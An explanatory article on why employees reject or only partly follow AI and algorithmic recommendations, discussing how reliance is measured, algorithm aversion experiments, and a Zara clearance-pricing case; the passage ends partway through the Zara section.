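# Why people at work often do not follow good AI recommendations

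## What following AI advice means and how it is measured

A decision support system is software that recommends a decision, which a person may then accept, change or reject. Such systems propose prices to shop managers, point radiologists to suspicious patches on a scan, and estimate for judges how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. The recommendation may come from a simple statistical formula or a large AI model.

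People at work reject a good deal of AI advice, including advice that is better than their own judgement. They may not trust the system, or they may not understand it well enough to know when to listen to it. Testing either explanation requires distinguishing between trust, understanding and following advice, which are easy to confuse. It also requires checking how researchers measured "following", because the same behaviour can score 40% on one measure and 79% on another.

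### Trust, reliance and understanding

A planner ordering winter jackets for a shop might expect to sell 100. An AI system then recommends 140, and she orders 112. Psychologists studied situations like this long before the advice came from AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the judge-advisor framework back to research on human advice. In this framework, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides how to use it.

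The planner's order is evidence of her reliance, meaning how far her decisions depend on the system's output. Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system because one expects it to do well. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, and notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. People may also reject advice from a system they trust. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2024) that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a planner with two minutes left before the order closes may accept a recommendation of 140 from a system she thinks is poor, while one who thinks highly of the system may still order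 112 because her stockroom is full.

A low rate of acceptance is not, on its own, evidence of low trust, but many experiments treat it that way because they have no better measure. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments in economics, Irlenbusch (2026) notes that researchers can rarely observe trust directly, so they use indirect measures such as whether people accept advice or delegate a task. He adds that these measures are informative only when considered alongside the incentives and information people had at the time.

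Understanding a system can also mean knowing its aim, knowing how it reaches its output, or knowing where it is accurate and where it is weak. If the jacket system's aim is profit over the whole season, but the planner thinks it is an empty stockroom by January, she has misunderstood the aim and 140 will look like a mistake to her. Understanding the system's reasoning would mean knowing, for example, that it gives heavy weight to last week's online searches. Understanding its accuracy would mean knowing that it forecasts well for jackets that were on sale last year and badly for new lines.

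A user can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. The planner could know which figures went into a forecast without knowing whether such forecasts turn out to be right. She could also learn from a year of records that the system forecasts jackets well and scarves badly, without knowing how it works. Irlenbusch points out that users rarely observe a system's data, objectives or pattern of errors directly, and form their beliefs from whatever signals the interface offers. A perception gap is a difference between those beliefs and the truth about the system.

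Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested what happens when people learn where an AI is strong and weak. They recruited 272 people online to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone. The other groups saw predictions from an AI that was right on 80% of the profiles. Some participants saw only the prediction, some also learned the overall 80% figure, and some saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. For the remaining group, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to sort profiles by how often the AI got them wrong, and displayed the AI's accuracy "for similar individuals" next to each prediction.

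Information about the AI's performance, at any level of detail, improved people's decisions. Confidence scores and accuracy figures for similar cases both helped them judge when to follow the AI, and the figures for similar cases helped slightly more. People's decisions improved even though the researchers had picked the AI's errors so that the displayed figure was misleadingly high in half of them. The participants were new to the task and spent only about 15 minutes on it, so the results may not apply to professionals who have used the same system for a year.

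### Compliance, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of following is raw compliance, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation. Some researchers call it adherence or agreement. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is an override. Calculating raw compliance requires only the recommendation and the final decision, so a company can do it from its ordinary logs. However, the figure includes every case in which the worker would have made the same decision without the recommendation.

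The switch rate leaves out cases where the person already agreed with the AI. It is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Computing it requires knowing what the person thought beforehand, so researchers typically use a two-stage procedure in which people commit to an answer before seeing the advice, as *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) explains.

At work, a claims handler or a nurse usually sees the case and the recommendation together. Schoeffer and colleagues call this a concurrent procedure, and call it sequential when people answer before they see the recommendation. They add that people in a sequential procedure may anchor on their first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed the right advice and rejected the wrong advice. Twenty of the studies used a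 sequential procedure, and 20 used novices as participants. Much of the laboratory evidence therefore comes from a procedure that most workplaces do not use and from people who do not do the job.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates how often people accept advice when they haven't recorded an answer before seeing it. It compares people who saw the advice with a control group who judged the same cases without it. Suppose 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 30% of the advised group do. The advice reduced disagreement by 10 of the 40 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is a quarter. This is a group average and doesn't show which people changed their minds.

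For numerical estimates, such as the planner's 100 jackets, the usual measure is the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The planner moved from 100 to 112 when the advice was 140, so her weight of advice is 12 / 40, or 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved halfway to it, and 1 that she adopted it.

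The formula can give meaningless values when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the system had recommended 101 and the planner had ordered 103, her weight of advice would be 3, which has no sensible interpretation. Researchers adjust the data to deal with this. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes cases where the advice and first forecast were less than five units apart and clips the remaining values to the range from 0 to 1. Calculated this way, participants gave a personal AI assistant a weight of 0.41 and a human expert 0.44. A pooled estimate from the same experiment puts the weight of the assistant's advice in people's final forecasts at 0.55. Both numbers are valid, but they are calculated differently, so a reader who compared the 0.41 with a 0.55 from another study could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference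 in trust.

The same average can also result from very different behaviour. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from a hundred planners who each moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or from 30 who adopted it fully and 70 who ignored it. A manager who wanted to change their behaviour would face a different problem in each case.

### One hundred claims

A worked example shows how far the measures can diverge. A claims handler at an insurance company decides whether to pay each of 100 claims or send it for investigation. Left to themselves, she and the AI would do as follows:

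- both give the right answer on 60 claims
- only the AI is right on 25
- only the handler is right on 10
- both give the same wrong answer on 5

The AI is thus right on 85 claims and the handler on 70. They disagree on 35.

Her score with the AI's help depends on when she switches to its answer in those 35 disagreements. She gets 70 claims right if she never switches and 85 if she always does. If she switches at random in 40% of the disagreements, or 14 times, on average she gains 10 of the 25 claims where only the AI was right and loses 4 of the 10 where only she was, for a total of 76. If she could switch exactly when the AI was right, she would get 95. She would still get the other 5 wrong, because nothing alerts her to a mistake that she and the AI share.

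Schoeffer and colleagues sort final decisions into four groups by whether the advice was right and whether the person took it. This table applies their scheme to the handler.

| What the handler does | Right advice accepted | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Wrong advice accepted | Raw compliance | Claims decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 65% | 70 |
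| Switches at random in 40% of disagreements | 70 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 79% | 76 |
| Always switches | 85 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 100% | 85 |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 85 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 95 |

Overriding right advice is under-reliance. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, which has a literature and a set of workplaces of its own.

A handler who ignores the AI still scores 65% in the compliance column, because the two of them often agree. The handler who switches in 40% of disagreements scores 79%. If one study reported the 40% and another the 79%, a reader would conclude that the second workforce was about twice as willing to listen to the AI, even though both figures describe the same handler. The 79% is also a poor guide to the quality of her choices. She would get 84 claims right if her 14 switches were all on claims where the AI was right, but only 64 in the worst case.

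Experiments also show that people's agreement with AI advice can stay almost the same while they switch to it less often. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which gave people advice from several AI systems at once, reports both measures for the same participants. In one comparison, their answers agreed with the advice 73% of the time, and they switched to it 44% of the time. In another, agreement was 70% and switching was 28%.

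*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) has enough detail to fill in all four groups. The AI in that experiment was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so about two in three overrides were mistakes. They had some ability to detect the AI's errors, since they rejected 39% of its wrong recommendations and 28% of its right ones. But they responded correctly, accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, on only about 64% of trials. Accepting every recommendation would have raised that to 75%.

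The same experiment varied the form of the advice, and the version with the most detail and explanation raised correct responses from 61.8% to 66.9%. People given this version were more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong, and no better at telling the two apart. Accepting more advice raised correct responses because the AI was right three times out of four, and with a worse AI the same change in behaviour would have lowered them.

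### When a person seeking accuracy should follow

Suppose the claims handler wants only to get as many claims right as she can. Then she should follow the AI if she thinks it is more likely than she is to be right when they disagree. In the example, the AI is right in 25 of the 35 disagreements (71%) and she is right in the other 10 (29%), so she should switch to the AI's answer when they disagree.

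She can work this out without counting the disagreements. The claims that both get right add equally to both totals, so the AI's lead among the disagreements (25 against 10) is the same as its lead overall (85 against 70). If she knows only the two overall accuracy rates, her best policy is to follow whichever is higher every time.

Both explanations for rejected advice are ways of getting this rule's inputs wrong. Suppose the handler knows that she is right on 70 claims but believes that the AI is right on only 60. Given that belief, it makes sense for her to override the AI whenever they disagree, and she ends up with 70 correct claims instead of 85. For someone trying to be accurate, low trust means underestimating the AI in this way. Algorithm aversion can lead to low trust. In experiments, people have avoided a superior algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. However, Hill (2026), in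 *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, cautions that this research does not justify a general claim that executives reject AI.

Another handler might rate the AI correctly, at 85, but put herself at 90. She too would override it every time and get 70 claims right. From a log of decisions, nobody could tell her apart from the colleague who underrates the AI, yet the two need different remedies. Seeing the AI's track record would correct the colleague's estimate, but this handler already believes the figure and needs to see her own mistakes. Neither of the two explanations strictly fits her case, because she trusts the system and has an accurate view of it.

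Not knowing where the AI is strong lowers accuracy in a different way. Suppose 25 of the disagreements concern car accidents, where the AI is right 22 times, and 10 concern storm damage, where it is right only 3 times. A handler who knew this would follow the AI on cars, trust herself on storms, and decide 89 claims correctly. A handler who has noticed some terrible advice about storm damage, and assumes the AI is equally bad elsewhere, overrides it on cars as well and drops back to 70. If she has the two categories the wrong way round, she gets 66, which is worse than having no AI. In both cases she misunderstands where the AI makes errors, and an explanation of its aim or reasoning would help only if it let her work that out.

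The rule assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If paying a fraudulent claim costs far more than investigating an honest one, the handler may reasonably override advice that is probably right. The rule also assumes that she cares about accuracy and not about how an override will look to her manager. Her chance of being right can also vary from claim to claim because she may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks, such as something she learned in a phone call. An override that looks stubborn given her average accuracy may therefore be reasonable.

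### What employees report about trust and training

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent attempt to measure how common low trust in AI is at work. The University of Melbourne, with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 32,352 of them employees, between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers asked how willing people were to trust AI for work, either by relying on its output or by sharing information with it, and counted anyone who was at least "somewhat willing" as trusting.

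By that fairly generous measure, 53% of employees trusted AI at work. The average was 45% in advanced economies and 63% in emerging ones, with Japan lowest at 31% and India and Nigeria highest at 81%. Among employees whose organisations used AI, about half in advanced economies said their employer offered training in responsible AI use, compared with about 70% in emerging economies. People with more training, knowledge and confidence in using AI tended to trust it more, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.45.

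The survey does not show that training builds trust, or that trust gets people to follow advice. It measured training and trust at a single moment, so the correlation could equally arise because people who already like AI sign up for courses. Use can also rise while trust falls. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while average trust fell from 4.5 to 4.3.

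The larger gap is that the survey did not record what the AI recommended, what the employee then did, or which of them was right. Two thirds of employees who used AI admitted that they had at some time relied on its output without evaluating it (24% rarely, 42% sometimes or more often), but this does not establish over-reliance, because the output may have been good. Employees who distrusted AI may likewise have been right to, if their system was bad. Most respondents also had chatbots in mind. Of those who used AI at work, 73% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and only 18% used specialised tools of the sort that make predictions or automate a workflow. A radiologist or warehouse packer who overrides recommendations many times a day could have given any answer to the trust question.

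## How visible mistakes reduced trust in forecasting experiments

Statistical formulas outperformed human forecasters long before modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better than people. A later analysis of 136 studies found that formulas had an average advantage of 10%. People often preferred the human forecast anyway. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing a formula make mistakes is part of the reason.

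### Betting on a model or on a person

Participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read the test scores, work experience, interview quality and other details of real former applicants, then forecast each one's performance as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

In the main version, the researchers randomly divided 361 people into four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results. A third made forecasts and also saw the model's, so they could compare the two. The last group skipped this stage.

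Before starting on ten new applicants, everyone had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten. They would earn $1 for each chosen forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

Suppose a participant predicts that a student will finish at the 70th percentile, the model predicts the 60th, and she finishes at the 40th. The model was closer, but the participant has still seen it miss by 20 percentiles.

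The researchers ran five studies, and in two of them participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers instead of making forecasts about students. Study 2 showed every participant both forecasters, and Study 4 asked participants to choose between the model and an earlier participant.

| Study | Participants | Task | Alternative to the model | Model's average miss | Human's average miss |
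|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students | Own forecasts | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | 206 | Students | Own forecasts | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | 410 | States | Own forecasts | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | 1,036 | States | Own forecasts | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
| 4 | 354 | Students | Another participant's forecasts | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

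Betting on the model was the better choice in every study. But in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. In Study 3b, this held even for people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right. Among them, 55% of those who had seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

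Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters, and for 610 of them (83%) the model had the smaller average error. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, people who had seen the model beat the human were still less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it forecast. In Study 3a, the difference could have been due to chance.

Study 3b repeated Study 3a with two and a half times as many people. Dietvorst and colleagues ran it because some earlier, similar studies had given weaker results. People who had seen both forecasters were again more likely to reject the model, but the effect was smaller than in Study 1. The correlation was about 0.38 in Study 1 and 0.15 in Study 3b, where the model's lead was much larger.

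### What the mistakes changed

Seeing the model's errors lowered people's trust in it. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had neither seen the model's forecasts nor made their own, and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's forecasts. People who saw their own, larger errors did not lose a similar amount of confidence in themselves. Lower confidence in the model statistically accounted for part of the drop in betting on it, but changes in self-confidence did not.

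Watching the model did give people a more accurate idea of how well it performed. In Study 3b, participants who had not watched it expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched it expected 15. The true figure was 6. Those who had watched it were still more likely to make the wrong bet, because the bet depended on which forecaster was better, not on how good the model was on its own.

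On average, participants also knew that the model was better. Those in Study 3b who saw both forecasters estimated that the model typically missed by 6.5 ranks and that they missed by 8.3. The actual figures were 4.4 and 8.3, so they judged their own error almost perfectly and overestimated the model's by about half. Someone who held those beliefs and wanted only to be accurate would still have bet on the model. Averages can hide individuals who thought they were better than the model, but Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human. Low trust in the model is therefore only part of the explanation.

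Self-confidence can also change behaviour while trust in the model stays the same. In Study 2, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while the others had to come within 5. Those with the easier target bet on the model less often. They were about as confident in the model as the others, but more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67).

### Letting people adjust the forecast

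Participants in the 2015 studies thought the model weighed information more consistently than people did, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey suspected that people disliked being unable to step in when the model seemed wrong, and they tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018).

A draft of that paper reports four studies. In one, 288 people forecast high-school students' scores on a maths test after reading that a model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the group that had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. In the group that could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. A third group could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students, and 73% chose it.

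People chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. In a study of 816 people recruited online, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could, 71% chose it whether the limit was 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% chose it when the limit was 2. The model's average error was 17.5 percentiles, far more than a 2-percentile change could fix, so people can't have chosen the model because they expected to correct its errors.

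In the first study, participants who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles also changed them by only 4.7 on average. In the last study, people who chose to adjust the model within that limit missed by 17.9 percentiles, about the same as those who used it unchanged (18.2). Those who chose to use the model's forecasts however they liked missed by 20.3, and those who worked without it missed by 24.5. Participants chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

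Being able to adjust the forecasts also affected people's confidence in the model. Those who had been able to adjust it in a first round had more confidence in its forecasts than in their own, while those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged had less. When everyone chose a method for a second round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model chose to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of the others. Trust can therefore result from using a system, as well as being a reason to use it.

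This remedy is harder to apply to yes-or-no decisions. A planner can order 135 jackets when the system recommends 140, but a claims handler deciding whether to pay a claim cannot make a small adjustment like that.

### Why other experiments found the opposite

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They then saw a second estimate, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. This estimate was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and was one pound off the true weight. Some people read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier guesses, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

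People who read that the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, while the others moved 30%. People showed the same preference when they forecast the popularity of songs and predicted how attractive one person would find another. The 199 researchers asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected people to favour the human advice.

A weight of 0.45 was still too low. According to Logg and colleagues, a person who gets advice from one randomly chosen stranger should generally move about halfway towards it, but people usually move only 30% to 35% of the way. An average of 415 guesses deserves more weight than one stranger's guess. The participants relied too little on both the algorithm and the crowd, though they relied more on the algorithm.

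The results conflict less than the names "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Participants in the photograph experiment saw one number and had no chance to see the algorithm make mistakes. The most similar participants in the 2015 studies were those who had no experience of either forecaster, and Logg and colleagues point out that they also chose the algorithm more often than the human. They add that later papers have cited the 2015 work as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, although its finding was about what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes.

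The two teams also compared the algorithm with different alternatives. In most of the 2015 studies, people chose between a model's forecasts and their own, and people tend to discount anyone's advice in favour of their own opinion. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other people, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants chose between its estimate and their own. But people's preference for their own opinion cannot explain the whole effect of visible errors, because it also appeared in Study 4 of the 2015 research, where the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

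Logg and colleagues also gave the same kind of advice to 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts regularly, and to 301 lay people. The professionals relied less on the algorithm, which made their forecasts less accurate.

All the conditions that reduce reliance in these experiments usually apply to an experienced employee, who has seen the system make mistakes, compares its advice with her own judgement, and knows the job. But visible errors do not always reduce reliance. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred the advice of a computer "expert system" after seeing it err.

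### Errors by generative AI

The models in these experiments were simple formulas that erred by giving numbers that were too high or too low. Generative AI can fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at ones they find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because failing at something easy makes a tool seem unpredictable.

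Researchers showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. They made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. They would earn $0.50 for each diagram the tool got right.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People bid 23 cents after the tool failed on simple diagrams and 25 cents after it failed on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Failures on simple diagrams lowered people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than failures on complex ones did, so the type of diagram affected attitudes without clearly changing behaviour.

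This supports the finding that visible errors reduce use, but it does not show that people overreact to them. A chance at $0.50 is worth 45 cents with a tool that succeeds nine times out of ten, and 25 cents with one that succeeds half the time. The value of using the tool fell by 20 cents between the best and worst versions, but bids fell by only 6 cents. People underbid most for the version that worked best. They may have doubted their ability to write good instructions or disliked the effort. The experiment also had no human alternative, so it cannot show whether people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than an AI's.

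### West Point cadets and the 45% figure

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in 2025. It compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

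Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion", which they define as rejecting correct AI advice, in 45.1% of trials among the public and 44.4% among the cadets. The underlying counts do not support the conclusion that both groups rejected nearly half of the correct advice they received.

The percentages are shares of 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets. Each person completed five easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so there should be about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice for the public and 524 for the cadets. The reported totals are close to these numbers, so they appear to include all such trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, would have had correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 of these, almost 90%, as rejections.

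A cadet guessing at random would have disagreed with correct advice half the time, or in about 130 trials. So at least around 100 of the 229 "rejections" must be trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. The true number is probably higher, because cadets got 77% of the aircraft right. The scoring rule would explain why these trials were counted as rejections. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when a person switched to it, so agreeing from the start counted as rejecting the AI, whereas raw compliance counts it as following the AI. The 45% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often either group turned down good advice.

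The results on wrong advice are more informative, because a person could switch to a wrong answer only after starting with the right one. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no clear difference in either group. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped them, but the cadets also knew more about AI, did better in practice and took the test three years after the public did.

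### Partly following advice on a pension

Like many decisions at work, choosing how to invest a pension has no single right answer. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice among 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55, recruited in spring 2024, whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Participants divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, saw a recommendation from an AI system and could then revise their choice. Their bonus depended on how the portfolio performed in a simulation.

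The researchers obtained two recommendations from OpenAI models using the same product information. GPT-4 Turbo's recommendation put more money into risky products than GPT-4o's. Each participant saw one of the two, chosen at random. The two groups' final portfolios would have differed as much as the recommendations did if everyone had copied the advice, and would have been about the same if everyone had ignored it. The actual difference was 37% of the gap between the recommendations. For example, the riskier recommendation had an expected return 3.1 percentage points higher than the other, and the people who saw it chose portfolios with an expected return 1.2 points higher.

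Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway. Adding a short written reason for the recommendation did not detectably change how far people followed it.

When the researchers asked participants afterwards, 27% said their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. Those who were mistaken moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios about as much as other people did, but less of the change was toward the advice.

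A perception gap seems to have reduced reliance on the advice, but the question came after the decision, so some people may have ignored the advice for another reason and then told themselves that their own portfolio was better. Following only part of the advice was also not clearly a mistake, because the riskier recommendation changed how much risk people took without detectably changing their expected return per unit of risk. Choi and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so the experiment cannot show whether participants would have followed a person more closely.

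### What laboratory choices can show about work

Dietvorst and colleagues chose at random who would see the model make forecasts, so the difference in betting must have come from what people saw. Company records usually cannot show cause this way, because the employees who have seen the most errors may also have the hardest cases or the longest experience.

The experiments also gave participants the same information as the model, so it was easy to call betting against the model a mistake. Employees may have information that a system lacks. The 2018 paper cites research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to computer forecasts reduced errors, while their small adjustments were unnecessary. If one of those companies allowed only small adjustments, as the experiments did, its staff might accept the system more readily, but the rule would block their most useful corrections.

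The share of people who bet on their own forecasts is also a poor guide to how often employees would override a system. Participants in the 2015 student studies made one choice that covered ten forecasts. A claims handler decides case by case, so she can distrust a system in general and still accept most of its recommendations.

Most participants were students or online workers who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task and saw the model make 10 or 15 forecasts. An employee might see thousands. She could get used to the system's errors, or one expensive mistake could make her distrust it for years. These experiments were too short to show which is more likely.

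In the first stage of the 2015 studies, participants who made or watched forecasts learned the right answer immediately after each one. At work, people may find out late or never. If a claims handler pays a claim that the AI recommended investigating, and nobody reviews it later, she will not learn whether it was fraudulent. If she follows the advice and the investigation finds nothing, she will see that the AI was wrong. She could therefore see far more of the system's mistakes than her own, even if the system is right more often than she is.

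## Why Zara's managers overrode a pricing tool that raised revenue

Unlike short experiments, company records can show how professionals treat a system's recommendations week after week, with their own pay at stake. The Spanish clothing chain Zara collected such records after it gave its managers a tool for pricing clearance sales. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) used them to study why managers so often overrode the tool's recommended prices.

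Zara holds a clearance sale after each of its two yearly seasons. One manager per country sets the prices, usually once a week, with the help of a small committee. Managers price garments in groups. For example, all the basic tops that cost €19.95 during the season get the same clearance price. Prices can fall but never rise, and once two groups share a price, they must keep the same price as each other for the rest of the sale. Each group with its own price is a "category", and a manager could have more than 200 of them at the start of a sale.

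### The old rule

Before the tool arrived, managers worked from a weekly report that showed how many weeks each category's stock would last at its current rate of sales. If that was longer than the time left in the sale, most managers usually cut the price, though Zara did not require them to. Managers also cut prices to merge two categories, which left them with fewer prices to set. They typically aimed to sell at least 90% of their stock.

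Suppose a manager has 900 skirts and 7 weeks left in the sale, and sells 100 a week at €20. The stock would last 9 weeks, so under the rule she would cut the price. At €15 she would sell 130 a week and run out just before the sale ends.

| Price | Sales per week | Sold in 7 weeks | Left over | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 100 | 700 | 200 | €14,000 |
| €15 | 130 | 900 | 0 | €13,500 |

The price cut brings in €3,000 by selling 200 more skirts at €15, but it loses €3,500 by taking €5 off each of the 700 the manager would have sold anyway. Clearing the stock therefore leaves her with €500 less, even if the 200 skirts would have been worth nothing unsold.

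The rule can also give the right answer. If a cut to €18 had sold all 900 skirts, revenue would have risen to €16,200. Whether a cut raises revenue depends on how many more skirts customers buy at the lower price, and the rule leaves that out.

### How the tool chose prices

The tool combined a forecast of sales at each possible price with a method for choosing the best sequence of prices. Caro and Gallien built both with Zara's pricing team, and describe how in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (2011).

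The forecast was a statistical formula that predicted an item's sales from the quantity Zara had originally bought, the days since it reached the shops, its recent sales, its price relative to the full price, and whether stock was so low that shops were probably missing sizes. The hardest part was estimating how customers would respond to a discount, because Zara rarely discounts anything during the season. In the first week of a sale, the formula used customers' responses from previous years. From the third week, it gave 85% of the weight to an estimate from the week just ended.

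A price that brings in the most money this week may leave too little stock for later weeks, or too much. Dynamic programming deals with this by working backwards. For the final week, it is easy to calculate the best price for any amount of stock, and how much that stock would earn. The week before, each possible price earns some revenue immediately and leaves some stock, whose value is already known from the first calculation. Repeating this back to the present gives a value for the current stock:

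value of stock now = the highest, over all allowed prices, of (revenue this week + value of the stock left next week)

The full calculation was too large to run, because sales are uncertain and Zara sells many sizes and colours in many shops. Caro and Gallien simplified it by treating forecast sales as certain. The software then planned prices for all remaining weeks, subject to Zara's pricing rules. Only the current week's prices took effect, and a week later the software made a new plan using the actual sales.

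The tool maximised revenue over the whole sale. In the skirt example, it would set the price at €20 rather than €15 and leave 200 skirts unsold, which would look like a failure under the old rule.

### The pilot in Belgium and Ireland

Caro and Gallien tested the tool in the clearance sale for the 2008 autumn-winter season. In Belgium, managers received the tool's prices for 12 groups of women's clothing and used the old process for the other 8. In Ireland, they did the reverse. Elsewhere in Western Europe, managers used the old process for everything.

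Zara measures a clearance sale by dividing its revenue by what the stock would have brought in at full price. The researchers compared the two sets of clothing within each country, then subtracted the difference between the same two sets in the rest of Western Europe. By this calculation, the tool raised this ratio by 2.7 percentage points in Belgium and 2.6 in Ireland.

The pilot's main result is a 5.8% increase in clearance revenue, based on a gain of 2.9 points on a typical score of about 50%. Caro and Gallien calculated that gain without one Irish clothing group for which managers had repeatedly rejected the tool's prices. With that group included, the average gain is 2.65 points, or about 5.3%.

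The Irish result alone would be weak evidence. When the researchers repeated the calculation for 2007, before the tool existed, they found an apparent gain of 2.3 points in Ireland and an apparent loss of 1.7 in Belgium. Such differences mostly cancel out when averaged, because the two countries tested the tool on opposite sets of clothing. The average was only 0.2 points in 2006 and 0.3 in 2007, so the 2.65 points in the pilot are good evidence that the tool raised revenue.

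Managers followed almost all of the tool's prices in the pilot. Whenever the tool and the old process produced different prices, the managers and the pricing committee discussed which to use.

### What managers did after the rollout

Zara then introduced the tool country by country. Managers had to use it in countries where Zara owned the shops, though they could override any price, and could ignore it in countries where a franchise company ran the shops. Zara expected both groups to follow the recommendations willingly, since the pilot had succeeded and managers' incentive pay was proportional to the revenue they generated.

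The records for the winter 2010 sale cover 34 countries with Zara's own shops and 22 with franchises.

| Manager's decision | Own-shop countries | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often overrode the tool by cutting a price that it recommended keeping. The average cut was 17.7% for managers and 14.2% for the tool's recommendations. The median cuts, 19.9% and zero, make the disagreement look larger than it was. If a tool recommends no cut in just over half of all cases, its median is zero however deep its other cuts are.

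The compliance rates of 61.0% and 46.4% include cases in which managers would have chosen the recommended price anyway. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not remove these cases because, after the rollout, nobody recorded what managers had planned to charge. The share of decisions the tool changed is therefore lower than these rates.

### Which recommendations they overrode

If managers were still using the old rule, they should have overridden the tool more often when a category had many weeks of stock left. They might also have overridden it more when they had many prices to set, since they usually saved work by merging categories.

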